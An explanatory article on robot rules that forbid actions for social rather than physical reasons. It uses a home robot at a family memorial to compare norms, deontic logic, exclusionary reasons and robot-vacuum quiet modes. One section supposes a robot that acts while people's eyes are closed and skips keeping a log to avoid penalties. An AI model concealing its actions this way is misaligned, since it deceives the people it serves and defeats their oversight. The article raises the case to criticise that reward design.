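# Forbidding a robot's actions for social reasons rather than for their physical effects

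## What it means to forbid an action for social reasons

Most rules that engineers give robots concern physical harm. The robot must not hit anyone, drop a pan of hot water or drive off a staircase. Other rules forbid an action because the people present would find it out of place, even if it would hurt nobody and leave the room as it was. For example, a robot should not wander about during a funeral or start talking to someone on a work call. Philosophers, logicians and social psychologists studied such rules in people long before robots could break them, and roboticists have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

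A family with a home robot is about to hold a memorial rite in the living room, and the mother tells the robot to sit still for ten minutes. Three minutes later, its cameras detect an empty cup on a side table. The robot would normally take the cup to the kitchen. It should stay seated this time, even though the floor is clear, nobody is within reach, and the trip would endanger no one.

A rule that keeps it there is a *norm-based prohibition*, which forbids an action in a given situation because a social norm does, whatever the physical effects. A safety constraint, by contrast, rules out outcomes such as collisions and allows any action that avoids them. The mother's instruction makes the rule explicit, but the rule does not depend on it. Even if she had forgotten to say anything, the guests would have been uncomfortable with a robot carrying a cup past them.

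### Norms and conventions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), calls a rule a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe two things. The first is that enough other people follow it (the empirical expectation), and the second is that enough other people expect them to follow it (the normative expectation). Some people conform only if they also believe that those who expect it of them may punish or reward them. An aunt at the memorial sits still because she has seen her relatives sit still at such rites and thinks they expect the same of her. If the rest of the family were chatting and refilling their glasses, she would feel free to get up.

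Bicchieri has good reason to include beliefs in the definition, because obeying a norm that forbids something usually involves no visible behavior. If nobody in the living room gets up, a norm may be the reason, or they may just be comfortable, and only their beliefs and expectations would settle which.

The condition on other people's conduct also distinguishes social norms from moral ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "the other soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. Laws differ from both kinds of norm because a state sets them out explicitly and attaches formal penalties, which no state has done for fetching cups during a family memorial.

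The standard account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In his first, rough definition, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem. In a coordination problem, people want their actions to fit together, and more than one way of fitting them together would work. Lewis took an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. It would have worked almost as well if the person called, or the older of the two, had rung back instead. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy,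 and gives greetings as a classic case, since some groups shake hands, some bow, and some kiss on the cheek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that regularity alone is not enough, since everybody eats and sleeps but neither is a convention.

Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms. Following a convention is in a person's own interest once others follow it, whereas a social norm often requires people to give up something they would rather have. She concedes that the boundary is blurry in real life. For example, a group may avoid smoking out of routine, come to disapprove of it, and eventually blame members who occasionally smoke. By then, a social norm exists. Many of the rules a household robot encounters are close to this boundary, and it is convenient to call such a rule a convention when it is a social norm whose content could have been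 different and worked equally well.

Stillness at a memorial mostly fits Lewis's description of a convention. Another family might mourn by singing or walking in procession, and a robot that sat still in a corner would then be behaving oddly. The choice is not wholly arbitrary, since movement draws the eye and people who want to concentrate have some reason to prefer quiet. Lewis allows for this, because the alternatives need not be equally good, only good enough that each person would do his part if the others did theirs. The robot therefore has to know something about this family, because it cannot work out the rule by reasoning about the furniture.

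Lewis remarks in passing that a Welsh speaker who stays silent during a conversation may still be conforming to the convention of his language. A robot, too, can conform by doing nothing. Lewis also notes that a child may conform without any reason for doing so, and he thinks such a child is not a party to the convention. A robot is probably in the same position. It can follow the family's norm without any beliefs about what the family expects, because the expectations that make the rule a norm are the family's own.

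### Obligatory, forbidden, permitted

A norm can make an action obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P). The logic of these statuses is called deontic logic, and its modern form goes back to G. H. von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951). Von Wright begins by asking what sort of thing can have these statuses, and his answer is acts. That suits the memorial, where the rule applies to the act of moving, not to how the cups are arranged.

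The statuses are interdefinable. In a later paper, *Deontic Logics*, von Wright reads O either as "it is obligatory that" or as "it is forbidden that not". So for an action *a*:

- F(*a*) = O(not *a*): moving about is forbidden exactly when refraining from it is obligatory.
- P(*a*) = not F(*a*): moving about is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden.

On this reading, everything obligatory is also permitted, provided the rules do not contradict each other, so "permitted" does not mean "up to you". The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls actions that are up to you "optional". During the rite, the robot is forbidden to move about and obliged to stay seated, while listening for its own name might be optional. Engineers have several notations for expressing such statements in software.

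### Other prohibitions of the same kind

A robot that speaks to someone on a work call interrupts them but doesn't move anything or injure anyone, so the rule against it is about as purely social as these rules get. The rule against staring is similar. Bicchieri lists "do not stare at someone you pass by" among unwritten prohibitions, and a robot can break it without leaving its spot if its camera head follows a visitor's face.

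Jumping a queue changes who gets served first but has no significant physical effect. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) use the example of a coffee queue to distinguish norms from shared tastes. Customers commonly take milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they do insist that everyone get in line.

Entering a closed private room can be forbidden for both physical and social reasons. The door could hit someone standing behind it, but a robot that opened doors very slowly to avoid this would still be intruding. The same is true of walking between two people who are talking, because in a narrow corridor the robot might also brush against one of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) notes that to pass between two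 people politely, a robot has to understand whether they are in conversation.

In mixed cases a robot can look well-mannered by accident. Francis and colleagues illustrate personal space with a radius of 1.2 metres around each person. A robot that only kept that distance from everybody would rarely pass between two people chatting in a hallway. But if the same two people stood three metres apart, it would drive between them as they talked. The memorial rite is a useful test case because the floor is clear, so if the robot stays still, distance-keeping cannot be the reason.

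### The parts of a robot that the rule must reach

The *controller* is the software that turns a robot's observations and tasks into motion, and engineers usually build it in layers. Perception software turns camera images, depth readings and sound into a description of the scene, such as six people on chairs, a side table, and a cup with its coordinates. The task planner decides what to do next, in units like "fetch the cup". Engineers used to write the planner by hand, but now it is often a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces the next step in words. The motion planner turns that step into a path and joint positions that avoid obstacles. Motor control then sends commands to the motors many times a second so that the body follows the path. A separate safety layer runs alongside and slows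 or halts the robot when, for example, a person comes too close or a joint pushes too hard.

If the robot runs the cup errand during the memorial rite, the motion planner finds an open route and the safety layer detects nobody nearby. Both work with distances and forces, so neither has a basis for stopping the robot. Only perception and the task planner handle the kind of information that could show a rite is under way.

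A rule placed only in the task planner may miss some of the robot's motion. For example, the head may turn towards a noise by reflex, or a battery routine may drive the robot to its charger, without going through the task planner. A grieving family would see no difference between these movements and planned ones. Some recent robots also merge the planners into a single network that turns images and words into motor commands, which leaves fewer places to insert a rule.

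### State, action, policy and reward

Engineers describe a robot's choices with terms from control theory and from reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and reward. The *state*, *s*, is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment. For example, the robot is seated by the wall, the cup is on the table, the family is in a half circle, and three minutes have passed. The *action*, *a*, is what the robot does next. It might set off towards the cup, or it might hold its posture and position. Holding is also an action, because the controller has to select it and the motors have to carry it out. A *policy*, π, maps states to actions, so that *a* = π(*s*). A *reward*, *r*(*s*, *a*), is a number that a learning robot receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. If the robot chooses an action ten times a second, sitting still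 for ten minutes takes 6,000 choices, and the policy has to return "hold" each time.

Suppose the designers give only one reward, +1 for each cup that reaches the kitchen. A well-trained policy will go for the cup whenever there is one, even during a rite. The designers could add a penalty for moving during a rite, but it will help only if the state records that a rite is going on. If *s* lists only the positions of people and objects, then a memorial and an evening of television with the same seating are the same state, and a policy that chooses one action per state must behave identically in both. So the state has to represent the *context condition*, the part of a rule that specifies when the rule applies, before the policy can act on it.

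Rewarding a robot for doing its job smoothly around people may not teach it manners, because many social competencies, according to Francis and colleagues, are matters of following conventions rather than optimising performance. Without a norm, for example, driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, so the robot has to find out which side people use. Yet Francis and colleagues also say that designers can treat most of the paper's principles, including compliance with social norms, as extra objectives for the robot to optimise, with weights that depend on the context. In their example, politeness matters less than arriving when a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor.

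These two positions are compatible. Optimisation can make a robot respect a convention that somebody has put into the objective, but the robot cannot work out the local convention from the physics. Another reason the memorial fits their framework awkwardly is that they define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its navigation goals without degrading the experience of those around it. The family would like the robot to have no navigation goals for these ten minutes.

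### What the robot has to represent

Malle and colleagues approached the problem from psychology, asking what human norms are like and what a machine would need to hold them. They define a norm, much as Bicchieri does, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others do too.

Their first requirement is that the representation mark which type of norm it is, because a planner uses each type differently. Prescriptions (obligations) generate goals. Permissions affirm goals that the robot already has. Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal if any action or consequence along the way is prohibited. This is the right way to handle the cup, because the goal of having it in the kitchen is acceptable but every plan for getting it there includes moving, which is prohibited.

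They warn that checking every candidate action against every known norm could quickly lead to a computational explosion. One remedy they suggest is for the robot to compare a goal with the short list of things the present context calls for, and to ask a person if it matches none of them. Fetching cups is not on the list for a memorial, so this check would catch it, but the robot would then interrupt the rite with a question.

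The other main requirement is that context activates the norms. In initial research, Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. The figure covers prescriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about prohibitions, but it suggests that a robot needs more than a few general rules of politeness. Contextual cues include the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. In the living room, the kind of event can change from one hour to the next, and the rule with it, while nearly all the other cues stay the same.

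A robot might switch to the norms for a particular setting in two ways. It could gather enough features to conclude that it is probably at a memorial, and then apply the norms for memorials. Or it could let single features trigger single norms, so that a person giving a speech triggers "be quiet", and rely on the features occurring in the right combinations. The second way needs no overall judgement about the scene, but a robot that had learned to sit still when it saw lit candles would also do so at a birthday party.

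Norms also vary in strength. English speakers largely agree on how to rank phrases from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues want the robot's representation of norms to include these degrees. Crossing the room for a cup in the third minute of the rite would rank near the top of the scale, while turning the head slightly towards a cough might only be frowned upon.

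## How forbidding an action differs from forbidding an effect

Engineers write an effect constraint as a condition on states. They choose a set *U* of unsafe states, such as every state in which the robot's body touches a person, and require the robot to stay out of it at every moment *t*:

*s*ₜ ∉ *U*

A norm-based prohibition is a condition on choices. Write *A*(*s*) for the actions available to the robot in state *s*, and *B*(*c*) for the actions that the norms ban in context *c*. At every moment the robot has to choose from what the ban leaves over:

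*a*ₜ ∈ *A*(*s*ₜ) − *B*(*c*ₜ)

During the memorial rite, *B* contains every way of moving about, and the hold action is most of what remains.

### A ten-second trip

Suppose that in the fourth minute of the rite the robot rolls one metre towards the cup at 0.2 metres per second, then reverses to its place by the wall. Each leg takes five seconds. The robot touches nothing and never enters a state in *U*. A thorough engineer might also compare the room before and after:

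*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ(after) − *x*ᵢ(before)|

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of object *i*, counting the robot as one of the objects, and *w*ᵢ is a weight for how much its displacement matters. Every object ends where it began, so *D* = 0. (The battery has lost a little charge, which nobody at a memorial would mind.)

The robot has still broken the rule, because at ten actions a second the trip consists of a hundred actions, all in *B*.

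Checking the room at every moment, and not only at the end, would still not reproduce the family's rule. The engineer could declare unsafe any state in which the robot is away from its place during a rite, and this would count the trip as a violation. But suppose a toddler pushes the robot half a metre to the side. The robot is now in an unsafe state through no action of its own, and the only way out is to drive back. Under the family's rule, it should stay where the toddler left it, because the mother asked it to sit still.

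### What ought to be and what ought to be done

Deontic logicians call a rule that the robot must be in its place an "ought-to-be" and a rule that it must not move an "ought-to-do". Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions*, illustrate the difference with university rules. "No food in laboratories" and "no more than four persons in a lift" concern states, however they came about. "No smoking" and "no opening of fire doors except in an emergency" concern acts. Most bodies of rules contain both. Criminal law can forbid states, such as possessing a certain drug, although people often describe it as being about acts alone.

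Kulicki and colleagues handle both kinds of prohibition together with a labelled transition system, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. Two arrows with different labels can have the same start state and the same end state, as "hold" and "roll out and back" do if each arrow covers ten seconds. A notation that marks only states cannot be used to allow one of these actions and forbid the other.

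Their solution builds on earlier work by two of the coauthors, Robert Craven and Marek Sergot. It colours the states green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable), and separately colours the arrows. The rule for the rite, slightly simplified, is then:

rite(start of τ) and moves(τ) → red(τ)

A transition τ is red if it begins during a rite and the robot moves in it. The colour belongs to the individual transition, not the type of action, so rolling a metre can be red during a memorial and green while people watch television.

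Kulicki and colleagues connect the two colourings with one principle, which they regard as hard to challenge: a green transition from a green state must lead to a green state. It follows that any transition from a green state to a red one is red, so if a broken vase is a red state, knocking the vase over is a red transition. But a red transition can also join two green states, as the ten-second trip does.

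### Meyer's reduction and the violation flag

Logicians have also tried to derive the status of an action from the states it leads to. The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer proposed a well-known reduction of this kind in 1988. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, restates it in one line:

F(α) = [α]V

In the expression [α]V, α is an action and V stands for a violation, or a "bad" state of affairs, an idea that Meyer took from the logician Alan Ross Anderson. The expression means that V holds after every way of performing α, in which case α is forbidden. The action is permitted if at least one way of performing it does not lead to a violation.

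If V depended only on the physical arrangement of the living room, the reduction would permit the ten-second trip. The trip ends with the room arranged as it was at the start, when V was false, so V would still be false at the end. For the reduction to forbid the trip, V must depend on something other than the room's arrangement.

A programmer can supply it by adding a variable to the state, the violation flag *v*:

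*v*ₜ₊₁ = 1 if *a*ₜ is in *B*(*c*ₜ), and 0 otherwise

If the programmer then declares every state with *v* = 1 unsafe, a robot stays out of unsafe states if and only if it never chooses a banned action. The norm-based prohibition is now an effect constraint, so software written to enforce effect constraints can enforce it without modification. The programmer can also do the reverse, turning a collision constraint into a list of banned actions by banning, in each state, every action that would lead into *U*.

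Either kind of rule can therefore take either mathematical form, but the two kinds differ in what a robot needs to apply them. A robot can use a pressure sensor to find out whether it has touched somebody. No sensor measures the flag *v*, so the software has to compute it from the context and the list of banned actions, which is the rule itself. If two robots roll the same metre in two identical rooms, and only one family is in the middle of a rite, only that family's robot has its flag set. The flag records that the robot broke a rule, so it doesn't exist independently of the rule.

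*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer game with a flag of this kind. Simulated agents collect berries, and some colours of berry are taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it cannot see the change itself. The game applies the same mark whether the berry was poisonous or harmless, because the mark depends only on the list of taboos.

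A designer also has to decide when the flag should reset. Meyer's original logic checks only the state at the end of a sequence of actions. The logician Ron van der Meyden pointed out that this has an absurd consequence. If it is permitted to open the door after killing the president, then it is permitted to kill the president and then open the door. The robot has the same loophole, because the flag defined above returns to 0 as soon as the robot holds still for one step. A trip followed by a tenth of a second of stillness would pass an inspection of the final state.

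Leaving the flag up permanently creates a worse problem, because every later action, including sitting still, would then end in a flagged state and be forbidden. Kulicki and colleagues raise the same objection using a debtor. If owing money is a bad state, and any action that ends in a bad state is forbidden, then a person with an overdue debt may not give flowers to a neighbour, or even repay half of what she owes.

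Meyer describes several repairs. One is to keep a separate flag for each norm, so that an old breach of one does not affect the others. Another is to call an action forbidden only if it takes the agent from an unflagged state to a flagged one. But if the flag stays up, a second trip during the same rite would not change it and so would count as neutral. Van der Meyden's own remedy, which counts a sequence of steps as permitted only if every step is permitted, fits the robot better. With a flag that resets and a check at every step, the robot commits a hundred violations on the first trip and another hundred on the second.

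*Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* distinguishes two readings of the reduction for actions whose outcome is uncertain. An action is forbidden either if every execution of it leads to a violation or if at least one does. Both readings have implausible results. If every execution must lead to a violation, a robot would be allowed to start its tidying routine during the rite, because the routine sometimes finds nothing to tidy. If one is enough, the robot could hardly answer a guest's question, because some possible answer would be rude.

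### What the difference means in practice

When a collision constraint blocks a robot's plan, the robot can slow down, take a longer route or wait for someone to move her feet. Slowing down does not help with the rite. At 0.05 metres per second instead of 0.2, the robot has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy, so any bump would be much gentler, but the family has to watch it move for forty seconds instead of ten. In the logic of Kulicki and colleagues, any instance of a forbidden action is also forbidden, so a ban on moving covers moving slowly or considerately. The acceptable substitutes are actions of another kind, such as noting the cup's position and fetching it afterwards.

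The two kinds of rule also differ in how reliably a robot can comply by stopping. A slow wheeled robot on a level floor can usually avoid a collision by stopping, and engineers rely on that as a fallback. Stopping is also appropriate at the memorial, but only because of what that particular norm forbids. A robot that freezes while crossing between two people who are talking is ruder than one that keeps going. A robot that halts in a coffee queue holds up everyone behind it, and one that does nothing when a guest holds out a hand snubs the guest. Even at the memorial, a robot that notices the rite late and stops in the middle of the half circle may be in a worse position than one that finishes retreating to the wall.

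Simulation helps much more with effects than with norms. Given masses, speeds and furniture positions, a physics simulator can predict whether the robot's arm will hit a lamp. It can also predict whether the robot will move, but not whether moving is forbidden, because that depends on a context and a rule that somebody has to supply.

The last difference is who may suspend the rule. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, partly based on interviews with children. Children typically say it would not be all right to hit another child even if the teacher allowed it, but that it would be all right to call the teacher by her first name if she allowed it. They treat conventional rules as depending on local authority and agreement, and moral rules as holding regardless.

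The rule of stillness looks conventional by this test. If the mother whispers that the robot may take the cup now, the trip becomes acceptable, although nothing about the room has changed. But her permission could not make it acceptable for the robot to ram a guest. A robot therefore needs to record who may lift a norm-based prohibition, but it should not let householders decide who may lift a constraint against injuring people.

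But Turiel's distinction is less clear for sacred matters. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias reported in 1993 that many people in Brazil and the United States condemned harmless but disrespectful acts, such as cleaning a bathroom with the national flag, and did not see them as mere breaches of custom. Some relatives may feel that way about disturbing a rite for the dead. If the aunt does, she would still object even though the mother's permission met the requirement in the robot's record.

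### If offence is an effect, why not put a price on it?

An engineer may reply that this distinction is unnecessary because offence is itself an effect. A guest who sees the robot pass is distracted and annoyed, and her annoyance is as real as a physical injury. The designers could include that annoyance in the state, assign it a penalty, and let the robot weigh the penalty against the value of a clean table. All constraints would then be constraints on effects, some physical and some psychological.

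Roboticists already think partly in these terms. In *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022) distinguish physical from psychological safety and note that research on robot arms has rarely looked at the psychological kind. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI models understand norms in video clips, counts reducing psychological harms such as stress as part of safety.

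An experiment at the University of Waterloo suggests that such effects are measurable. In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) had people play a competitive scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. He randomly assigned participants to face a robot that either broke norms or did not. The norm-breaking robot took the participant's object instead of its own, damaged boxes marked "fragile" to reach an item, made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory, and used part of the participant's turn to finish its own. Lawrence used questionnaires and video, and recorded skin conductance and heart rate variability through sensors on the hand. Participants who met the norm-breaking robot trusted it less, enjoyed the game less and reported more discomfort, and their physiological readings also shifted. He had predicted that they would also find the robot less competent,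 but his summary of the results does not list that effect.

This supports the engineer's claim that norm violations have effects on people, but it is weak evidence about harmless violations. Damaging a box is a physical effect, and taking someone's object or turn puts them at a disadvantage in a competition. Only the noise resembles the robot's trip across the living room. Since the same participants experienced all four violations, the overall differences between the groups cannot show how much the noise contributed.

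Even if a harmless breach does upset people and designers can estimate by how much, the estimate depends on the norm. The same trip on a television evening would annoy nobody, so a robot that predicts annoyance must represent, in some form, what this family expects during a rite. It might learn this from people's reactions without storing an explicit rule. The norm would then be implicit in the training data, which suggests that penalising offence is a way of representing the norm rather than replacing it.

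#### Reasons that do not go on the scale

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a different account of what rules do. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to commandeer a tradesman's van. A friend urges the soldier to consider whether this is a good idea, but he replies that he is under orders and that deciding this is not his job. For him, the order is both a weighty reason to take the van and a reason not to act on some of his other reasons. Raz calls the latter an *exclusionary reason*.

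The living room example shows why this could matter to a designer. Suppose each cup in the kitchen is worth 1 point and a trip during the rite loses 5. With one cup on the table, the robot stays put. With six cups, which it can collect in one trip, it goes, because 6 is more than 5. But the mother's instruction had no exception for six cups. On Raz's account, her instruction means the robot should not count the cups as a reason to go, however many there are. An exclusionary reason excludes only the reasons within its scope, and a fire in the kitchen would presumably fall outside it.

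The engineer can reasonably answer by setting a penalty of 1,000 points for moving and 100,000 for leaving a fire to burn. The robot would then behave as if it had an exclusionary reason in every case the designers thought of. But to choose those numbers, they had to decide which benefits should never outweigh the rule, and that decision is itself the exclusion, expressed as penalties. Raz's argument shows that an estimate of how annoyed the guests will be is not enough to set the penalties, though it does not prove that using penalties must fail.

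Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a learning robot a reward for its task and state the norms separately as a constraint in logic. The robot looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint. In one of their examples, a home care robot earns more for getting through a medication reminder, a shower and breakfast quickly. But people expect the shower before breakfast on most days and the medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and they think it fine to linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that combining speed and these expectations in a single reward has many pitfalls, and they cite work showing that one reward number cannot express some common goals.

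Their system still relies on values, though. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever results from the available actions with the highest expected value. Makarova and Abbas therefore describe the norm as having an implicit reward. An engineer who prefers numerical penalties could fairly cite this as partial support. Their method also guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, so a very different policy may be better.

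#### Rules that bind when nobody is watching

If the trip is wrong only because it offends the family, then an unseen trip should be fine. Suppose the family closes its eyes for a minute of silent prayer, and the robot rolls quietly enough that it has only a 2% chance of being noticed. If the penalty for offending the family is 20 points, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, which is less than the 1 point for the cup, so the robot goes. If the family found the trip in the robot's camera log that evening, they would think it had disobeyed.

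Penalizing only the offence that people actually feel also rewards the robot for hiding its actions. It could reduce the expected penalty by waiting until people's eyes are closed, or by not keeping a log. An engineer could prevent this by penalizing the breach itself, whether or not anyone notices. But the violation flag records that breach, so the robot would again be representing the rule.

This reply does not work for every norm. The family may want stillness only so that nobody is distracted. If everyone went out to the garden for the last three minutes, the rule would serve no purpose, and most people would say it had lapsed. But people generally expect others to stay out of a guest's bedroom even when it is empty. Bicchieri's definition covers both cases, because the community's expectations determine when a norm applies. The designers therefore have to find out what the family expects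 of the robot when nobody is looking, which they cannot learn from the amount of offence they observe.

#### Silly rules

Some rules seem to have no useful effect, yet groups defend them fiercely. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules". They define a rule as important if one person's compliance directly gives somebody else a material benefit, as obeying a speed limit does, and as silly if it doesn't. Their example is a dress code. Onlookers may take offence at a bare head and punish it, but it does them no material harm. The authors stress that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them.

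Ethnographers report that men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used nine, and shot most of the game with a shotgun. A robot that learned arrow-making by copying only the useful steps would leave most of this out. It would then resemble the one man in the village who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with them.

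Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups keep such rules because they provide information. In their simulations, each group has 100 members, some of whom punish rule-breakers while others never do, and nobody knows the proportion in advance. Members meet in pairs, in which one is the potential victim of a breach and the other is a bystander. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. In both cases, members see whether the bystander is a punisher, which helps them judge whether the group is worth staying in.

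Silly rules let members learn this without risking anything important. Groups with many silly rules held together better after a false scare about enforcement, and broke up faster when enforcement had really collapsed. But this was true only if the rules used up few points. When punishers lost 0.02 points per meeting for showing that they were ready to punish, groups with many silly rules fell apart quickly, while groups with the fewest kept their size.

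Köster and colleagues found a related benefit in the berry game. A berry is worth 4 points, but eating a poisonous one reduces the value of later berries to 1 point after 100 steps, and the delay makes it hard for agents to connect the harm with its cause. An agent that zaps another loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is marked as a taboo-breaker, the zapper also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. When the game also made a harmless berry taboo, agents got more practice at enforcement. They learned to punish and to comply faster and more stably, and did better in the middle stages of training.

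These results support only part of the pricing objection. They show that the annoyance caused by a single breach can be a poor measure of a rule's value, which comes from many small acts of compliance across the group. But information and practice are also effects, only delayed and spread out. The engineer can still hold that effects justify having the rule, but not that a robot could calculate them one trip at a time.

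It is also unclear how far the argument extends to robots. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, potential rule-breakers comply only when the bystander is a punisher, so compliance is a sign of enforcement. If a robot sits still no matter who is in the room, its compliance is not such a sign. Stillness at a memorial is also not entirely silly, since it helps people concentrate. Köster and colleagues give a purer example, the colour of clothes people wear to a funeral.

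Silly rules are also useful to researchers because nobody can work them out from their consequences. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 invented norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A model that follows such a rule must have learned it from the community in the test, because the rule prevents no harm and is unlikely to appear in training data.

### Personal distance and other mixed cases

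Many rules for robots combine a physical purpose with a social one. Rezaei and colleagues treat personal distance as a category separate from safety and politeness. They note that personal distance is closely tied to how safe people feel around a robot, and that the acceptable distance depends on culture and situation.

A rough calculation can separate the distance a robot needs to avoid a collision from the distance it keeps for social reasons. A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *r* and braking deceleration *b*, needs a distance of *vr* + *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. If *r* is half a second and *b* is 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second needs 0.14 metres. If it keeps the 1.2-metre radius that Francis and colleagues use as an illustration, the risk of collision explains only the innermost 14 centimetres, and the rest is for comfort and custom. At 1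 metre per second the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, so avoiding a collision already requires more space than the social radius does.

The stopping distance grows with speed and is the same in every country, but the outer ring varies between groups, and a person can waive it by beckoning the robot closer. A single fixed radius would not record which part a guest may waive, so it makes sense for the controller to store an inner limit as an effect constraint and the outer ring as a norm.

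Passing on the right is mixed in another way. Londoño and colleagues list it with personal space as a social constraint on robot navigation. The choice of side is an arbitrary convention, but breaking it has physical effects, because people dodge the robot or bump into it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' terms, this makes the rule important rather than silly.

Engineers also ban actions outright for safety. Rezaei and colleagues say that a safe robot should pause a dangerous cutting tool when a person touches it, and should not use the tool around people at all. Like the rule at the memorial, the wider ban removes an action from the options in a certain context. But the mother can suspend her own rule just by saying so, and a robot that let someone suspend the cutting tool ban that way would be dangerous.

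## Writing the rule into the controller

The formula *a*ₜ ∈ *A*(*s*ₜ) − *B*(*c*ₜ) depends on the context *c* and the list of banned actions *B*, and somebody has to put both into a form that software can read before the robot can do what the mother asked. The available forms range from a timer in a phone app to a sentence of ordinary English, and some work much better than others for the memorial rite.

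### Quiet hours and no-go zones

The two simplest forms are already on sale. Many robot vacuum cleaners have a Do Not Disturb mode, a rule whose context condition is the time of day. On Roborock's Q7 models, the mode runs from 22:00 to 08:00 by default, and owners can change the hours in an app. If the rite is due at three o'clock, the mother could set the period to 15:00–15:10.

Brands differ in what the robot refrains from during that period. A Q7 plays no voice messages, does not resume an unfinished job after recharging, and does not empty its dustbin into the dock. According to Xiaomi's *How to use the Do Not Disturb mode*, the X20 Max starts no cleaning, including scheduled jobs, and finishes interrupted jobs when the period ends. But on most of the models covered by eufy's *Will the Schedule Clean and Auto-Return Cleaning features work* (2025), scheduled cleaning still goes ahead.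 A family that changes brands but keeps the same quiet hours could therefore have the vacuum cleaner running during prayers.

A rule based on clock time also works poorly when the event doesn't start on schedule. If an uncle's train is late and the rite starts at 15:20, the robot will stay still during the small talk and set off for the cup during the rite. In its manual, Roborock tells owners not to run the cleaner in a room where a child is sleeping. That condition depends on the situation rather than the hour, but the owner has to notice the child.

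No-go zones are rectangles the owner draws on the robot's map. iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?* recommends them for pet bowls and clutter, and they apply whether the owner starts the robot by phone, by voice or with the button on top. Samsung's *How to Set a No-go Zone for Your Jet Bot* (2022) adds a social use, "a personal area that you wish the device would not enter". The robot does not need to treat a guest's bedroom differently from a tangle of cables, as long as it stays out of both.

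The mother could draw a zone over the whole living room except the robot's place by the wall. But a zone restricts only where the robot is, so the robot could still swivel its head and wave its arm there. She would also have to remember to delete the zone afterwards.

### Rules with a condition and an action

A more flexible form replaces the clock with a description of the situation. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write a norm as a list of context conditions followed by a status and an action:

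C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ F(A)

The status can also be O or P. For the memorial, the rule might be:

rite(living room), in(living room, robot) ⇒ F(move)

When the rite ends, the first condition becomes false and the rule stops applying, whatever the time. If the robot is in the kitchen, the second condition is false, so the robot can keep loading the dishwasher.

Sarathy and colleagues also attach an interval between 0 and 1 to each rule. The middle of the interval indicates how likely the rule is to hold, and a wide interval means that the evidence is thin. In their library example, the rule against yelling has the interval [0.9, 1] and the rule against talking has [0.3, 0.6]. The robot might likewise hold [0.9, 1] for "no driving about during a rite" and [0.3, 0.6] for "no turning the head". Somebody still has to choose how confident the robot must be in a rule before it obeys. The interval also doesn't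 measure how serious a breach would be, and people may merely frown on breaking a rule that the robot is quite sure exists.

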